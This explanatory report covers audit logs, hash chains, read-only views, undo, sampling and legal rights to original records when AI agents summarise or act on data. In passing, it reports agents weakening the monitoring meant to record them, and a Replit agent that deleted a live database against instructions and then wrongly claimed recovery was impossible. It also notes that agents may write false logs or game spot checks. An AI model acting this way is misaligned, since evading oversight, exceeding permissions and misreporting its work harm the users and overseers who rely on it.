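Researchers disagree about whether to log the agent's reasoning. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, argues that a log should record why an agent decided to act as well as what it did. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out because it varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The CTXGAP results suggest that a log without the reasoning loses little useful information. For the sample entry, the customer's email probably explains the mistake better than anything the agent wrote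 about it.

### How a hash chain works

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can alter its record of past events. Developers often use a hash chain to make a log *tamper-evident*, so that people can detect later changes. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with a matching code.

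In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here are three entries with shortened, made-up fingerprints. (Real ones are usually 64 characters long.)

| Entry | What happened | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent lists November's invoices | GENESIS | 7c1e |
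| 2 | Agent marks invoice 1187 as paid | 7c1e | b930 |
| 3 | Agent reports that all but two have paid | b930 | 42fa |

Entry 1 has no earlier entry to reference, so it stores a fixed word instead. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "GENESIS".

Now suppose somebody changes entry 2 to say that the owner, not the agent, marked the invoice as paid.

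1. An auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets e608.
2. Entry 3 still stores b930 as the fingerprint of entry 2, so the two don't match and the auditor knows that something has changed.
3. A more careful forger also replaces b930 with e608 in entry 3. But that changes the content of entry 3, so its own fingerprint is now 1d77 instead of 42fa.

If there were an entry 4, it would still contain 42fa, and the forger would have to change that too. A forger with full access to the log can recalculate every later entry, which would make the forged chain consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype takes about 48 millionths of a second per entry, so recalculating 10,000 entries at that speed would take about half a second.

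Someone outside the system therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the firm's accountant has an email from that evening containing the fingerprint 42fa, a log that now ends in 1d77 must have changed. The copy protects only the entries made before it, so a forger could still rewrite later ones.

The end of a chain is its weakest part because no later entry depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log, the chain alone revealed the change at every position except the last entry. Somebody could also cut off the last 50 entries and leave a shorter chain that passes every check.

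A chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged. If the agent changes an invoice by a route that the logging software doesn't cover, the log will show no sign that an entry is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their design doesn't guarantee completeness. A chain also protects false entries. If an attacker takes over the computer, anything it logs from then on may be false, and the fingerprints will still match.

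### Who writes the log

A log that the agent writes is an agent report in another format. The agent decides what to include and can make the same false claims as in any other report. The log may still be useful as a statement of what the agent was trying to do, but it can't serve as a check on the agent.

The software that runs the agent is better placed to keep the log, because every request passes through it on the way to the invoicing service. It can record the exact request and reply before the agent describes either, as well as what the owner asked for, what the agent read and who approved the change. Its main weakness is that it misses anything that doesn't pass through it. The company that runs the software may also have a motive to edit the log after an expensive mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had at times weakened the monitoring meant to record them, so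 the agent should not have permission to change the log or the software that writes it.

The service that receives the action can also keep a log. An invoicing service can record a change to invoice 1187 whichever route the request took, but it has no record of the customer's email or the owner's request. Chan and colleagues think that logs from the company running the agent are more useful for understanding the agent's behaviour, while the service's logs may show more about the tool's effects.

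The service's log may also record an agent's changes as the owner's if the agent signs in with the owner's account. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to an agent's requests, which could be as simple as an extra line in each message. The service could then tell the agent's changes from the owner's, and could refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards.

Comparing two logs can reveal an action that one of them missed. If the invoicing service recorded 41 changes by the agent in November and the software running the agent recorded 40, one request bypassed that software or one of the logs is wrong. The comparison is most useful when different organisations keep the two logs, because a company that supplies both the agent and the invoicing service could alter both logs.

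### What researchers have built and tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a working recorder in about 1,500 lines of Python. It goes beyond a simple chain by collecting entries into batches of, say, 100. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole batch. It links that fingerprint to the previous batch and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls.

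Batches also let someone check one entry without seeing the rest. In a batch of 100, the check requires the entry and seven other fingerprints. A customer who disputes invoice 1187 could confirm that the firm hadn't altered entry 2 without learning anything about its other customers. But the customer would still need the firm to provide the entry. If the firm has lost it, the customer can use the published fingerprint to prove only that a log existed.

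The tests used mostly artificial data. The researchers generated logs of up to 10,000 events and tried four kinds of tampering: editing entries, deleting them, reordering them, and keeping two versions of the log to show to different people. The full system caught every attempt and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the code works, though a correct hash chain catches edited entries by design. The result for duplicate logs is more informative because each version was internally consistent. None of the partial systems caught the deception, and only a comparison with the published fingerprints exposed it.

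The recorder caused no practical slowdown, adding about 48 microseconds to a typical action. Preparing a fingerprint for publication took longer, about 30 milliseconds. The researchers also replayed five real sessions by a coding agent and found a similar pattern, but those sessions contained only 38 events and no approvals or delegation between agents.

In another test, the researchers planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the relevant entries. Searching an ordinary log for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the structured log by field returned only the right entry. However, the test involved no real investigators, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves. They also compared their system with a plain text search, not with the commercial monitoring tools that many companies already use.

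The blockchain is the least convincing part for most users. It helps when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on who would hold the evidence. The researchers say storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that parties who agree in advance may do better with a timestamping service. They didn't test these alternatives side by side. For the design firm, a daily email to the accountant would probably be enough.

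Ojewale and colleagues, at Brown University, describe a trail that covers a longer history, including how an organisation chose a model, what data it trained the model on, how it tested and released the system, and what it changed afterwards. Each approval is a separate entry with the name of the person who decided, the reasons and any conditions. An organisation could require an approval entry before any entry that records a new version being put into use.

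The main example is an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer. Months later, the bank's underwriters tell the customer that the mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, what instructions it had and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and tracking tools. An audit trail would put it in one timeline, though the bank would still have to find out why the chatbot gave bad advice.

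This matters to small firms too. If the design firm's assistant started marking invoices as paid too readily in November, the cause might be an update by the vendor. The firm could find the mistakes in its own log, but it would need the vendor's log to see what had changed.

Ojewale and colleagues published a small open-source library that adds this kind of logging to common tools for training and running models. They describe the effort and overhead as modest but report no measurements of either, and they call for studies of how auditors and developers use such logs. Their prototype checks only the log file itself, so a log missing its last ten entries would pass, even though they say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short. They suggest keeping evidence with an outside timestamping service, which would fix this for entries up to the latest timestamp.

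Yu proposes a reusable piece of code that programmers can attach to each function an agent calls, instead of writing separate logging code for every tool. This should reduce accidental gaps in the log. But the published example records less than the stated aim. It saves only the time, the session and the function's name, plus the error message if the function fails. Such an entry would show that the agent had updated an invoice, but not which one or why.

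### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. An assistant that tracks invoices probably isn't in this category.

Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

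The aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that, for other systems, the Act doesn't say exactly what data to record. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or similar protection, so a provider could comply with a log that its own staff can edit, although that log would be much weaker evidence in a dispute.

Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Mishcon's *Article 26* has almost the same wording for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Neither has to keep logs that only the other controls, so a company that buys an AI service should find out which logs each party holds.

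None of these duties applies yet. Those for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III
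- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I

The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated this October, reports that the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

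The six-month minimum may be too short for many disputes. Robodebt's victims, for instance, needed payslips from years earlier. A system that makes decisions with slow effects should arguably keep its logs for longer. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to outlast the agent, because harm can appear after it has stopped running. The three articles are about keeping logs, but whether people can see the entries about themselves depends mostly on other laws.

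### Privacy, storage and logs nobody reads

A thorough log of an agent's actions also records much of what its user did. If people use agents for their shopping, correspondence and accounts, the company running the agents could build a detailed picture of their lives. Chan and colleagues warn that governments and companies could abuse this information, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies.

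Many business customers want less logging. AI companies have offered them services that don't store their prompts or the model's replies, although Google's version in early 2024 still kept logs for 72 hours. A customer using such a service can't ask the company later to reconstruct what an agent did. Automatic monitoring is a partial alternative, since software can block a forbidden action as it happens without storing everything else. But it can only catch problems that somebody anticipated.

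Encryption helps if the auditor needs only a few entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But the keys for a whole batch come from one batch key, and a court that ordered the company to hand over that key could open every entry in the batch.

Hash chains also make it hard to honor requests to delete personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the sensitive content outside the chain, encrypted, and destroy the key when deletion is requested. In this design, destroying one entry's key isn't enough, because the company could recalculate it from the batch key. The researchers don't claim that their method complies with European privacy law. Compliance may depend on what the remaining entries reveal.

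Audit trails take little storage for a small firm. An entry in the full Agent Flight Recorder takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. If the design firm's agent has five sessions a day, with 59 actions in each, on 250 days a year, it produces 73,750 entries, or about 38 megabytes, which is about the size of a few photographs. Storing the complete text of everything the agent read would take more space, but still not much for a small firm.

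The researchers estimated that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. At one event a second, a batch of 100 closes in under two minutes. The design firm's agent would take about a third of a working day to fill one, so a forger would have hours to change recent entries. Closing batches hourly, full or not, would reduce that to about an hour.

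Of everything an audit trail requires, human attention is the hardest to reduce. Ojewale and colleagues expect large systems to produce millions of entries and want software to summarise them and flag anything unusual. The auditor would then have to trust a summary to include what matters, which is the problem the log was supposed to solve. As with benchmark logs, people can use models to help choose which entries to read. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest rewarding people for checking. A company would put up a deposit, which anyone could claim by proving that the company had tampered with its log.

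A small firm can avoid reading most of the log by searching for one kind of entry. The design firm's accountant could list every invoice that an agent manually marked as paid since the last visit, then look for each payment on the bank statement. The list would include invoice 1187, and the check might take ten minutes a quarter.

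## Software that keeps a way to the original record

The accountant's ten-minute check depends on one program that can list every invoice the agent marked as paid and another that shows the bank statement to anyone with the password. Designers have other ways to keep records accessible to people who rely on summaries, and some are much older than AI agents.

### Detail on demand

In *The Eyes Have It* (1996), Shneiderman gave designers of visual displays a rule he had rediscovered in ten projects: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." His FilmFinder worked this way. The design firm's owner might start with a chart of all customers, filter out those who have paid, and click on invoice 1187.

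Linking an overview to the original records spares people from reading everything while keeping all of it available. It fails when the overview gives them no reason to click. An owner who sees "All but two have paid" with a small arrow beside it probably won't click the arrow. "All but two have paid (10 of 34 invoices read)" is hardly longer, and most owners would want to know about the other 24.

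In his paper, Shneiderman also asked for a history of the user's actions, so that people could undo them, and a way to extract what they found for use elsewhere. The slogan omits both, though they matter more once an agent can change the records.

### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, people argued publicly about how much detail Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code should hide. The tool used to name each file the agent opened and show how many lines it had read. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reports that version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and put the details behind a keyboard shortcut. In its notes for that version, dated 27 January, Anthropic mentioned only that the line would change from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finished. In February, the complaint reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, through a blog post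 titled *Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down*.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied there as bcherny. When the product launched, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong, but by February it often ran for minutes, hours or days. Longer runs produce more output, and users had complained that there was too much of it. Terminals have little room and only one size of type, and some are slow to redraw. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for more than a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

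These are good reasons. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison in July that the first version had required close monitoring of "every single little thing it tried to do". Few people would want to work like that all day. In the discussion under Boris Cherny's post, one user asked for an option to hide all the code, saying that plans, decisions and questions were enough.

The people who objected had been using the file names to steer the agent. One chief technology officer said that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business. This person would watch the first three seconds to check that the agent was looking in the right place, then do something else. Other users interrupted the agent when they saw it open the wrong file, which saved time and money. A count such as "Read 3 files" is useless for this because it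 doesn't show which files the agent read. Cherny answered that the line gave people some understanding of what the model was doing, and that later versions might be able to hide more.

The users also argued about security. One had discovered that Claude Code was reading a file of SSH keys, the secret codes used to log in to other computers, only because the display named the file. Another replied that anyone who relies on spotting one line in a stream of output was never secure. The second user is right that software should block access to such files, but a block covers only the files somebody thought of in advance, and seeing file names might alert a user to the ones nobody did.

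The most serious objection was that expandable detail can fail people who use screen readers. One such user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, explained that a screen reader speaks text in order, so its user can't glance at a long output and skip most of it: "The text is either spoken to me or it doesn't exist." The short display no longer included file names. The verbose mode did, but mixed them with the model's thinking, the work of other agents and the full contents of files, all of which the user would have to listen to. Showing file names on the main display had been the usable middle option, and the user asked for a simple setting to restore it.

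Anthropic instead changed verbose mode to show file names and search patterns without the other material, which moved behind the shortcut Ctrl+O. This was close to what most critics wanted, but several kept replying that they didn't want verbose mode, apparently because they remembered what it used to do. Cherny agreed that "we probably should have renamed it." The change also caused trouble for people who had liked the old verbose mode, including one whose scripts saved its output as a log.

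From 17 February, updated versions displayed the current file's name while the agent was reading it, but removed the name afterwards. The software already has the names and discards them when the line collapses, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a modification that restores them. The modification shows up to three names. For longer lists, it shows the last name and the number of others, so it needs hardly any extra space.

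In March, Anthropic also began to collapse requests to outside services into one line, such as "Queried" followed by the service's name. If the design firm's agent fetched invoices this way, the line wouldn't show whether it had asked for all of November's invoices or only the ten newest. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that Ctrl+O expands these lines too.

Claude Code gained a mode for screen-reader users on 20 July, according to Agentpedia's *Claude Code Screen Reader Mode*, which quotes the announcement. Anthropic says the mode provides plain text in reading order, a label at the start of each message, and numbered menus. When the agent proposes a change to a file, the user can hear the added and removed lines before approving it. Anthropic says in *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* that it built the mode "with and for screen reader users". The mode came about five months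 after the complaint, and users have to turn it on themselves. The guides don't make clear whether it reads out file names.

Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* explains that Qwen Code, a competitor to Claude Code, shows full detail by default and remembers the user's choice if they switch to a compact view. The version of Claude Code that Qwen compared it with defaulted to the compact view and returned to it after every restart.

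The people who complain on Hacker News aren't typical users, and Cherny may well be right that most people liked the new display. But people can like a display that makes them miss more mistakes, and nobody published a test of whether this one did. The users lost a cue that they had seen while they could still stop the agent. They didn't lose any records, because their files and session logs were still on their computers.

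Sometimes software should show the full detail before it lets the user proceed. Claude Code keeps a list of actions it has recently blocked, which the user can go back and approve. Since 30 October, it has not let the user approve any action on that list that they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short (Anthropic, 2026). Requiring a full view of every file the agent opens would be too annoying, but it makes sense when someone is about to give permission.

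### Links to the exact row

A link can save the owner from searching for the record behind a claim. Accounting software gives every invoice an identifier, and an agent can include those identifiers in its report. If the agent writes that a customer hasn't paid for a logo, the owner clicks on the sentence and opens invoice 1187. The accounting software should display the invoice, because the agent's copy could contain the same mistake as the sentence.

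Links make it easy to catch an invented invoice or a wrong amount. But a link can also lead to a real record that doesn't support the claim, and a reader can't tell this from the link alone. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations from four AI search engines. About 75 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and only about 52 percent of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those systems are several generations old, so the rates have probably changed.

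Links to individual records also work poorly for checking totals and omissions. "All but two have paid" depends on 34 invoices, and the owner can't check the other 32 from links to the two unpaid ones. A link to the whole table, with the date filter and number of rows visible at the top, would be better because the owner could see that the agent had fetched only ten invoices.

A record can also change after the agent reads it and before the owner does. If the agent reports on Monday that an invoice is unpaid and the customer pays on Tuesday, an owner who opens the invoice on Wednesday may conclude that the agent was wrong. Showing when the agent read the record would prevent this.

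### A view that works without the agent

A *read-only view* lets people look at records but not change them. For the design firm, it could be a second login to the accounting software, with its own password. The agent doesn't control what appears there, and the view keeps working if the agent breaks or the firm cancels its subscription to the agent. The owner also can't change anything by accident while browsing.

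A separate view of the changes can show files that an agent tool's own review panel leaves out. In December 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in a forum thread, *Arbitrary limit to changed files in agent chat?*, that the panel for reviewing the agent's work listed one changed file, while Git, a separate program that tracks changes to code, showed four. Someone who reviewed only the panel would have approved three files without seeing them. The agent may have done nothing wrong, since the fault seems to have been in the panel.

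Users can sometimes build such a view themselves. During the Claude Code dispute, one developer released claude-devtools, a free program that reads the session logs on the user's computer. According to Sawers, the program reconstructs the files the agent read and changed, its searches, and the work of any agents it started. The developer wanted more detail than the short display gave and less clutter than verbose mode.

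However, this program could stop working if Anthropic changed the log format, and Claude Code has a setting that deletes old session files after a number of days. Like any logs, these also show only what the agent did, not whether its changes were correct.

If the agent can edit the ledger, a read-only view of it will contain any mistakes the agent makes, so the owner also needs access to the bank's website or a history of who changed what.

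### Files the owner keeps

The accounting software and the bank's website both belong to companies that can close an account or shut down. In *Local-first software* (2019), Martin Kleppmann, Adam Wiggins and colleagues proposed keeping the main copy of people's work on their own devices. Servers would hold extra copies and pass changes between devices, but the work would remain available without the servers. The paper's seven ideals include letting people work offline, keeping their files readable for decades, and ensuring that no company can take their data away.

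This is harder to make work for several people at once. If two people edit the same document offline, the software has to combine their changes later. The researchers used *conflict-free replicated data types*, or CRDTs, which store data so that every device ends up with the same result, whatever order the changes arrive in. They built several prototypes, including a drawing program and a shared task board. Conflicts between users were less of a problem than they had feared, but the stored history grew large enough to slow the programs down.

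Keeping files on the firm's own laptop isn't enough to protect them, because an agent could read and edit them as any other program could. But the owner can open them with a different program, copy them somewhere the agent can't reach, and compare the two copies later. The firm also becomes responsible for its own backups, and a small firm may be worse at that than Intuit.

For most businesses, a regular export is more practical than replacing their software. The owner could download the ledger every month as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open, and store it where the agent has no access. If an invoice from September looks different in December, the old file will show what it used to contain. The export is only a snapshot, though, and may leave out attachments or the history of each entry. Kleppmann and colleagues also note that exported data can be hard to use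 if the program that could read it no longer runs. This would be much less of a problem for a table of invoices than for an interactive design file.

### When a vendor narrows the route

People can export their data only if the vendor allows it. On 29 May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, restricted how apps could fetch messages through its API. Newly installed commercial apps that Slack hadn't approved for its marketplace could request a channel's history only once a minute, and each request returned at most 15 messages. At that rate, copying 100,000 messages takes more than four and a half days. Slack's new terms also prohibited outside apps from exporting data in bulk through the API.

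Slack presented the limits as a way to protect customers' data. The concern is reasonable, since an app that can copy every message can also leak them. But the limits also hindered companies whose search tools and agents compete with Salesforce's own. Customers still had some direct access, because programs they wrote for themselves kept the higher limits and administrators could still use Slack's export feature. Customers without programmers who had relied on an outside app to keep a searchable copy were worse off.

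Direct access to the original record matters more as people use agents instead of screens to see their data. If a vendor limits what outside programs can fetch while its own agent can still read everything, customers may end up asking that agent about their own messages because every other way is too slow. Before buying a vendor's software, a firm could run a full export and check whether anyone can read the result without that software.

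### Undo and the Replit database

Version history keeps earlier copies of a record, usually with the time and author of each change. Undo uses that history to restore an earlier version. Claude Code has a form of undo in which pressing Esc twice lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. People can then let an agent try something without checking every step, because they can reverse a mistake when they find it.

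In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but The Register and Fortune reported that it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies.

Lemkin wanted to know whether he could recover the data. The agent told him that it had destroyed all the earlier versions and that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore a database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and wrote that it had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could have restored.

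Lemkin's posts are the main public evidence that the data was recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and called the deletion unacceptable. He promised to separate the databases developers experiment on from those customers use, and to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The agent may not have been hiding anything, since a language model can write a confident answer about backups without checking for any. Either way, a user needs a restore button that works without the agent, and should test it before anything goes wrong. Lemkin was lucky that the agent's claim to have destroyed the backups was false, and an agent shouldn't have permission to delete them.

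Undo has limits even when it works. It can't recall a payment reminder that has already reached a customer. Restoring a whole ledger to Monday's version removes the agent's mistake but also any real payments entered on Tuesday, so a history for each invoice is more useful than one for the entire database. Somebody also has to notice the mistake while the old version still exists. If the software keeps versions for 30 days, an accountant who finds a November error in January can't undo it.

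### How many records to read

An owner who checks a random sample of records still has to decide how many to open. Suppose 1 percent of a large set of invoices contain a fault. Each invoice the owner draws has a 99 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all *n* of them are sound is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, the owner needs that to be no more than 5 percent:

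0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The owner therefore has to read 299 invoices, which takes about five hours at a minute each. The number rises quickly as faults become rarer:

| Share of records with a fault | Records to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size is almost the same for 34,000 invoices as for a million, which makes sampling attractive for large companies. Sampling saves a small company much less work. The design firm issues about 408 invoices a year, so a 1 percent fault rate would mean four bad ones, and the owner would have to read 215 invoices to have the same chance of drawing at least one of them.

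The calculation also assumes that the owner recognises a fault on sight, but people in the experiments on checking often didn't. An owner who recognises only half of the faults would need to read 598 invoices for a 95 percent chance of noticing a fault.

The agent must not draw the sample, because the formula works only if every record has the same chance of selection. If an agent chose from only the ten newest invoices and all the faults were in the other 24, the owner would find none. The agent might also favor tidy examples or fail to pick at random, since language models aren't reliable sources of random numbers. An agent that could identify which invoices the owner would check could also take more care with those than with the rest.

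After the agent finishes its report, the owner can export the full list of invoices directly from the accounting software, number the rows, and have a spreadsheet pick some at random. This sample can't include an invoice that nobody entered, so the owner should also pick a few finished jobs from the calendar and check that each has an invoice in the ledger.

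## Legal claims to the original record

The owner of the design firm can draw a random sample of the invoices because they belong to the firm. A defendant, a patient or a loan applicant depends on records that somebody else keeps, and may need a legal right to see them. Long before AI agents wrote summaries, courts and regulators had to decide which original records must stay available when a summary is used in their place.

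### Summaries in court

Suppose the design firm sues a client over several years of work, and the evidence includes 4,000 invoices, timesheets and emails, too many for a jury to read. In American federal courts, Rule 1006, in Article X of U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), lets the court admit "a summary, chart, or calculation" as evidence of what the records contain, if the records are admissible themselves and "cannot be conveniently examined in court". The firm "must make the underlying originals or duplicates available for examination or copying, or both" to the client at a reasonable time and place, and the court can order the firm to produce them in the courtroom.

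This wording took effect on 1 December 2024 and settled a disagreement among the federal appeals courts, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024). The summary now counts as evidence whether or not anyone has also introduced the records behind it. A separate new rule, in *Article I · General Provisions*, covers charts that only help a jury follow an argument. These charts aren't evidence, and jurors normally can't take them into their deliberations. A table made by the firm's agent could fall under either rule, but if the firm wants to use it to prove what the 4,000 documents contain, the client's lawyers get the documents.

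The rule gives access to someone who wants to find errors in the summary. The client's lawyers will look hard for an invoice the agent counted twice, while people who check their own agent's work often miss obvious errors. But the rule applies only once there is a lawsuit, and it helps only parties who can afford to have someone read the documents.

### When a printout is not a copy

US regulations require drug manufacturers to keep their test records as originals, true copies or other accurate reproductions. The Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency interprets this requirement, but the guidance itself isn't binding.

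A true copy must preserve the content and meaning of the original, including its metadata, which is the contextual information needed to understand it. For example, the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". If the original was "dynamic", meaning that a user could interact with it, the copy must be too.

If a laboratory balance prints each weight on a strip of paper, the strip is the original record, and the company has to keep it or a true copy. But a printout can't replace the file saved by an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. A chemist can process the file again in other ways, while the printout shows one fixed view. If that view doesn't include the full spectrum, it may leave out evidence of a contaminant.

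The guidance gives another example from chromatography, which separates a mixture and shows its ingredients as peaks on a graph. An analyst who moves the baseline can make a peak look smaller or larger. A company that reprocesses such a test therefore has to keep every result, including the ones it didn't use. It also can't throw away scraps of paper after someone copies the readings into a notebook. Even if it has good scientific reasons to reject a result, it must keep that result on file with the investigation that justified the rejection.

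By this standard, the design firm's monthly CSV export isn't a true copy, since it may lack the history of each entry. Drug inspectors need that history to catch companies that repeat a test until a batch passes. An agent's one-line report of such a test would be further from the original than the printout.

The FDA also recommends that the people responsible for a record's content not have administrator rights to alter files and settings. An agent that keeps a company's books and can also edit their history would not meet that recommendation.

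### Access to data about oneself

A loan applicant in the European Union who suspects that the lender has her income wrong can use Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to find out whether an organisation is processing data about them, and to get a copy. The organisation must also tell them why it uses the data, who has received it, how long it expects to keep it, and the source of any data they didn't provide themselves. For some fully automated decisions, it must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The first copy is free, and the organisation usually has one month to respond, with two more for difficult requests.

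In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who had asked CRIF, a credit agency, for a copy of his data and received a summary. The court held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, so a lender couldn't satisfy Article 15 of the GDPR by having an agent paraphrase an applicant's file. People can get extracts or whole documents only where they need them to use their rights effectively.

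Article 15 leaves out a good deal:

- **Companies' data.** It protects people, so if the design firm is a company, it can't use Article 15 to get its ledger from an accounting service. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives business customers separate rights to take their data with them when they switch cloud services.
- **Other people's data.** A copy must not harm the rights of others, and an applicant can't ask how the lender treated her neighbours. She couldn't use it to uncover an error like Robodebt's averaging across many people's files.
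- **Data that no longer exists.** Article 15 doesn't require anyone to keep a record. Other parts of the GDPR tell organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it.

The last gap matters most when AI turns a recording into a written record and someone then deletes the recording. Police forces and hospitals have to decide whether to delete such recordings.

### Police reports written from audio

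Draft One, from the American company Axon, writes police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and turns the transcript into a narrative. It does not use the video. The officer can add details by speaking or typing. The officer also fills in bracketed gaps, edits the text and signs a statement that it is accurate.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes safeguards against officers signing reports they haven't read. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. It can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words, although moving words around counts as changing them. These settings can show that an officer looked at the draft, but not that the officer compared it with the video. By default,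 Draft One won't write reports about felonies or arrests, but departments can change that.

The guide describes a new permission for viewing videos and images, which is off by default when a department creates a new role. Without it, people in that role can still read transcripts and use Draft One, but they can't compare the text with the footage. A department may have good reasons to limit who watches its footage, but anyone who writes or checks reports should be able to see it.

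In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One didn't save its drafts. When officers pasted the text into another records system and closed the window, the original disappeared. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. A colleague pointed out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, whereas the software and the officer each write part of a Draft One report. If the report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the software or the officer wrote that.

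Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office required a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, so a keyword search found more than 3,000 from about four months.

California has since required police departments to keep the AI's first draft of any report written with AI for as long as they keep the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The law, SB 524, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires the report to name every program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," and the officer to sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Utah's law requires a disclaimer and a check for accuracy, but EFF considers California's stronger because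 it also protects the first draft.

When the law passed, EFF expected it to cause major problems for departments that used Draft One. Axon responded by announcing a setting, due in December 2025, that keeps the first draft. The setting is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. It saves only the AI's original version, not the officer's later edits. Anyone with that version and the final report can still see what changed overall.

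They still can't see everything that went into the draft. Axon doesn't store the details an officer adds by speaking or typing, and its log shows only whether the officer added any. If the first draft describes a driver as slurring his words, the software may have found that in the transcript, or the officer may have typed it in beforehand. The footage could settle the question, but SB 524 requires the audit trail only to identify the footage and doesn't itself set how long the department must keep it. An optional Axon setting deletes drafts along with the footage. A California department that keeps its reports longer than its footage would break the law by using that setting, and Axon advises such departments to leave it off.

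### A disclaimer is not a draft

A recent Arizona court case showed that disclosing AI use in a report helps little without the draft. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) covers a man arrested in October on suspicion of drunk driving. The state trooper's report ended with a note that a program called Truleo had helped write it and that its content reflected the trooper's own observations. According to the full story, carried by WOND Radio under the same title, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He found no basis for holding the man but didn't rule out the case returning. The trooper's department says its policy requires officers to check each draft against the body-camera footage.

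Fenzel then dealt with a report written with Draft One. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that he rejected a felony charge mainly because the narrative described no specific threat. He let the lesser charges stand but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed.

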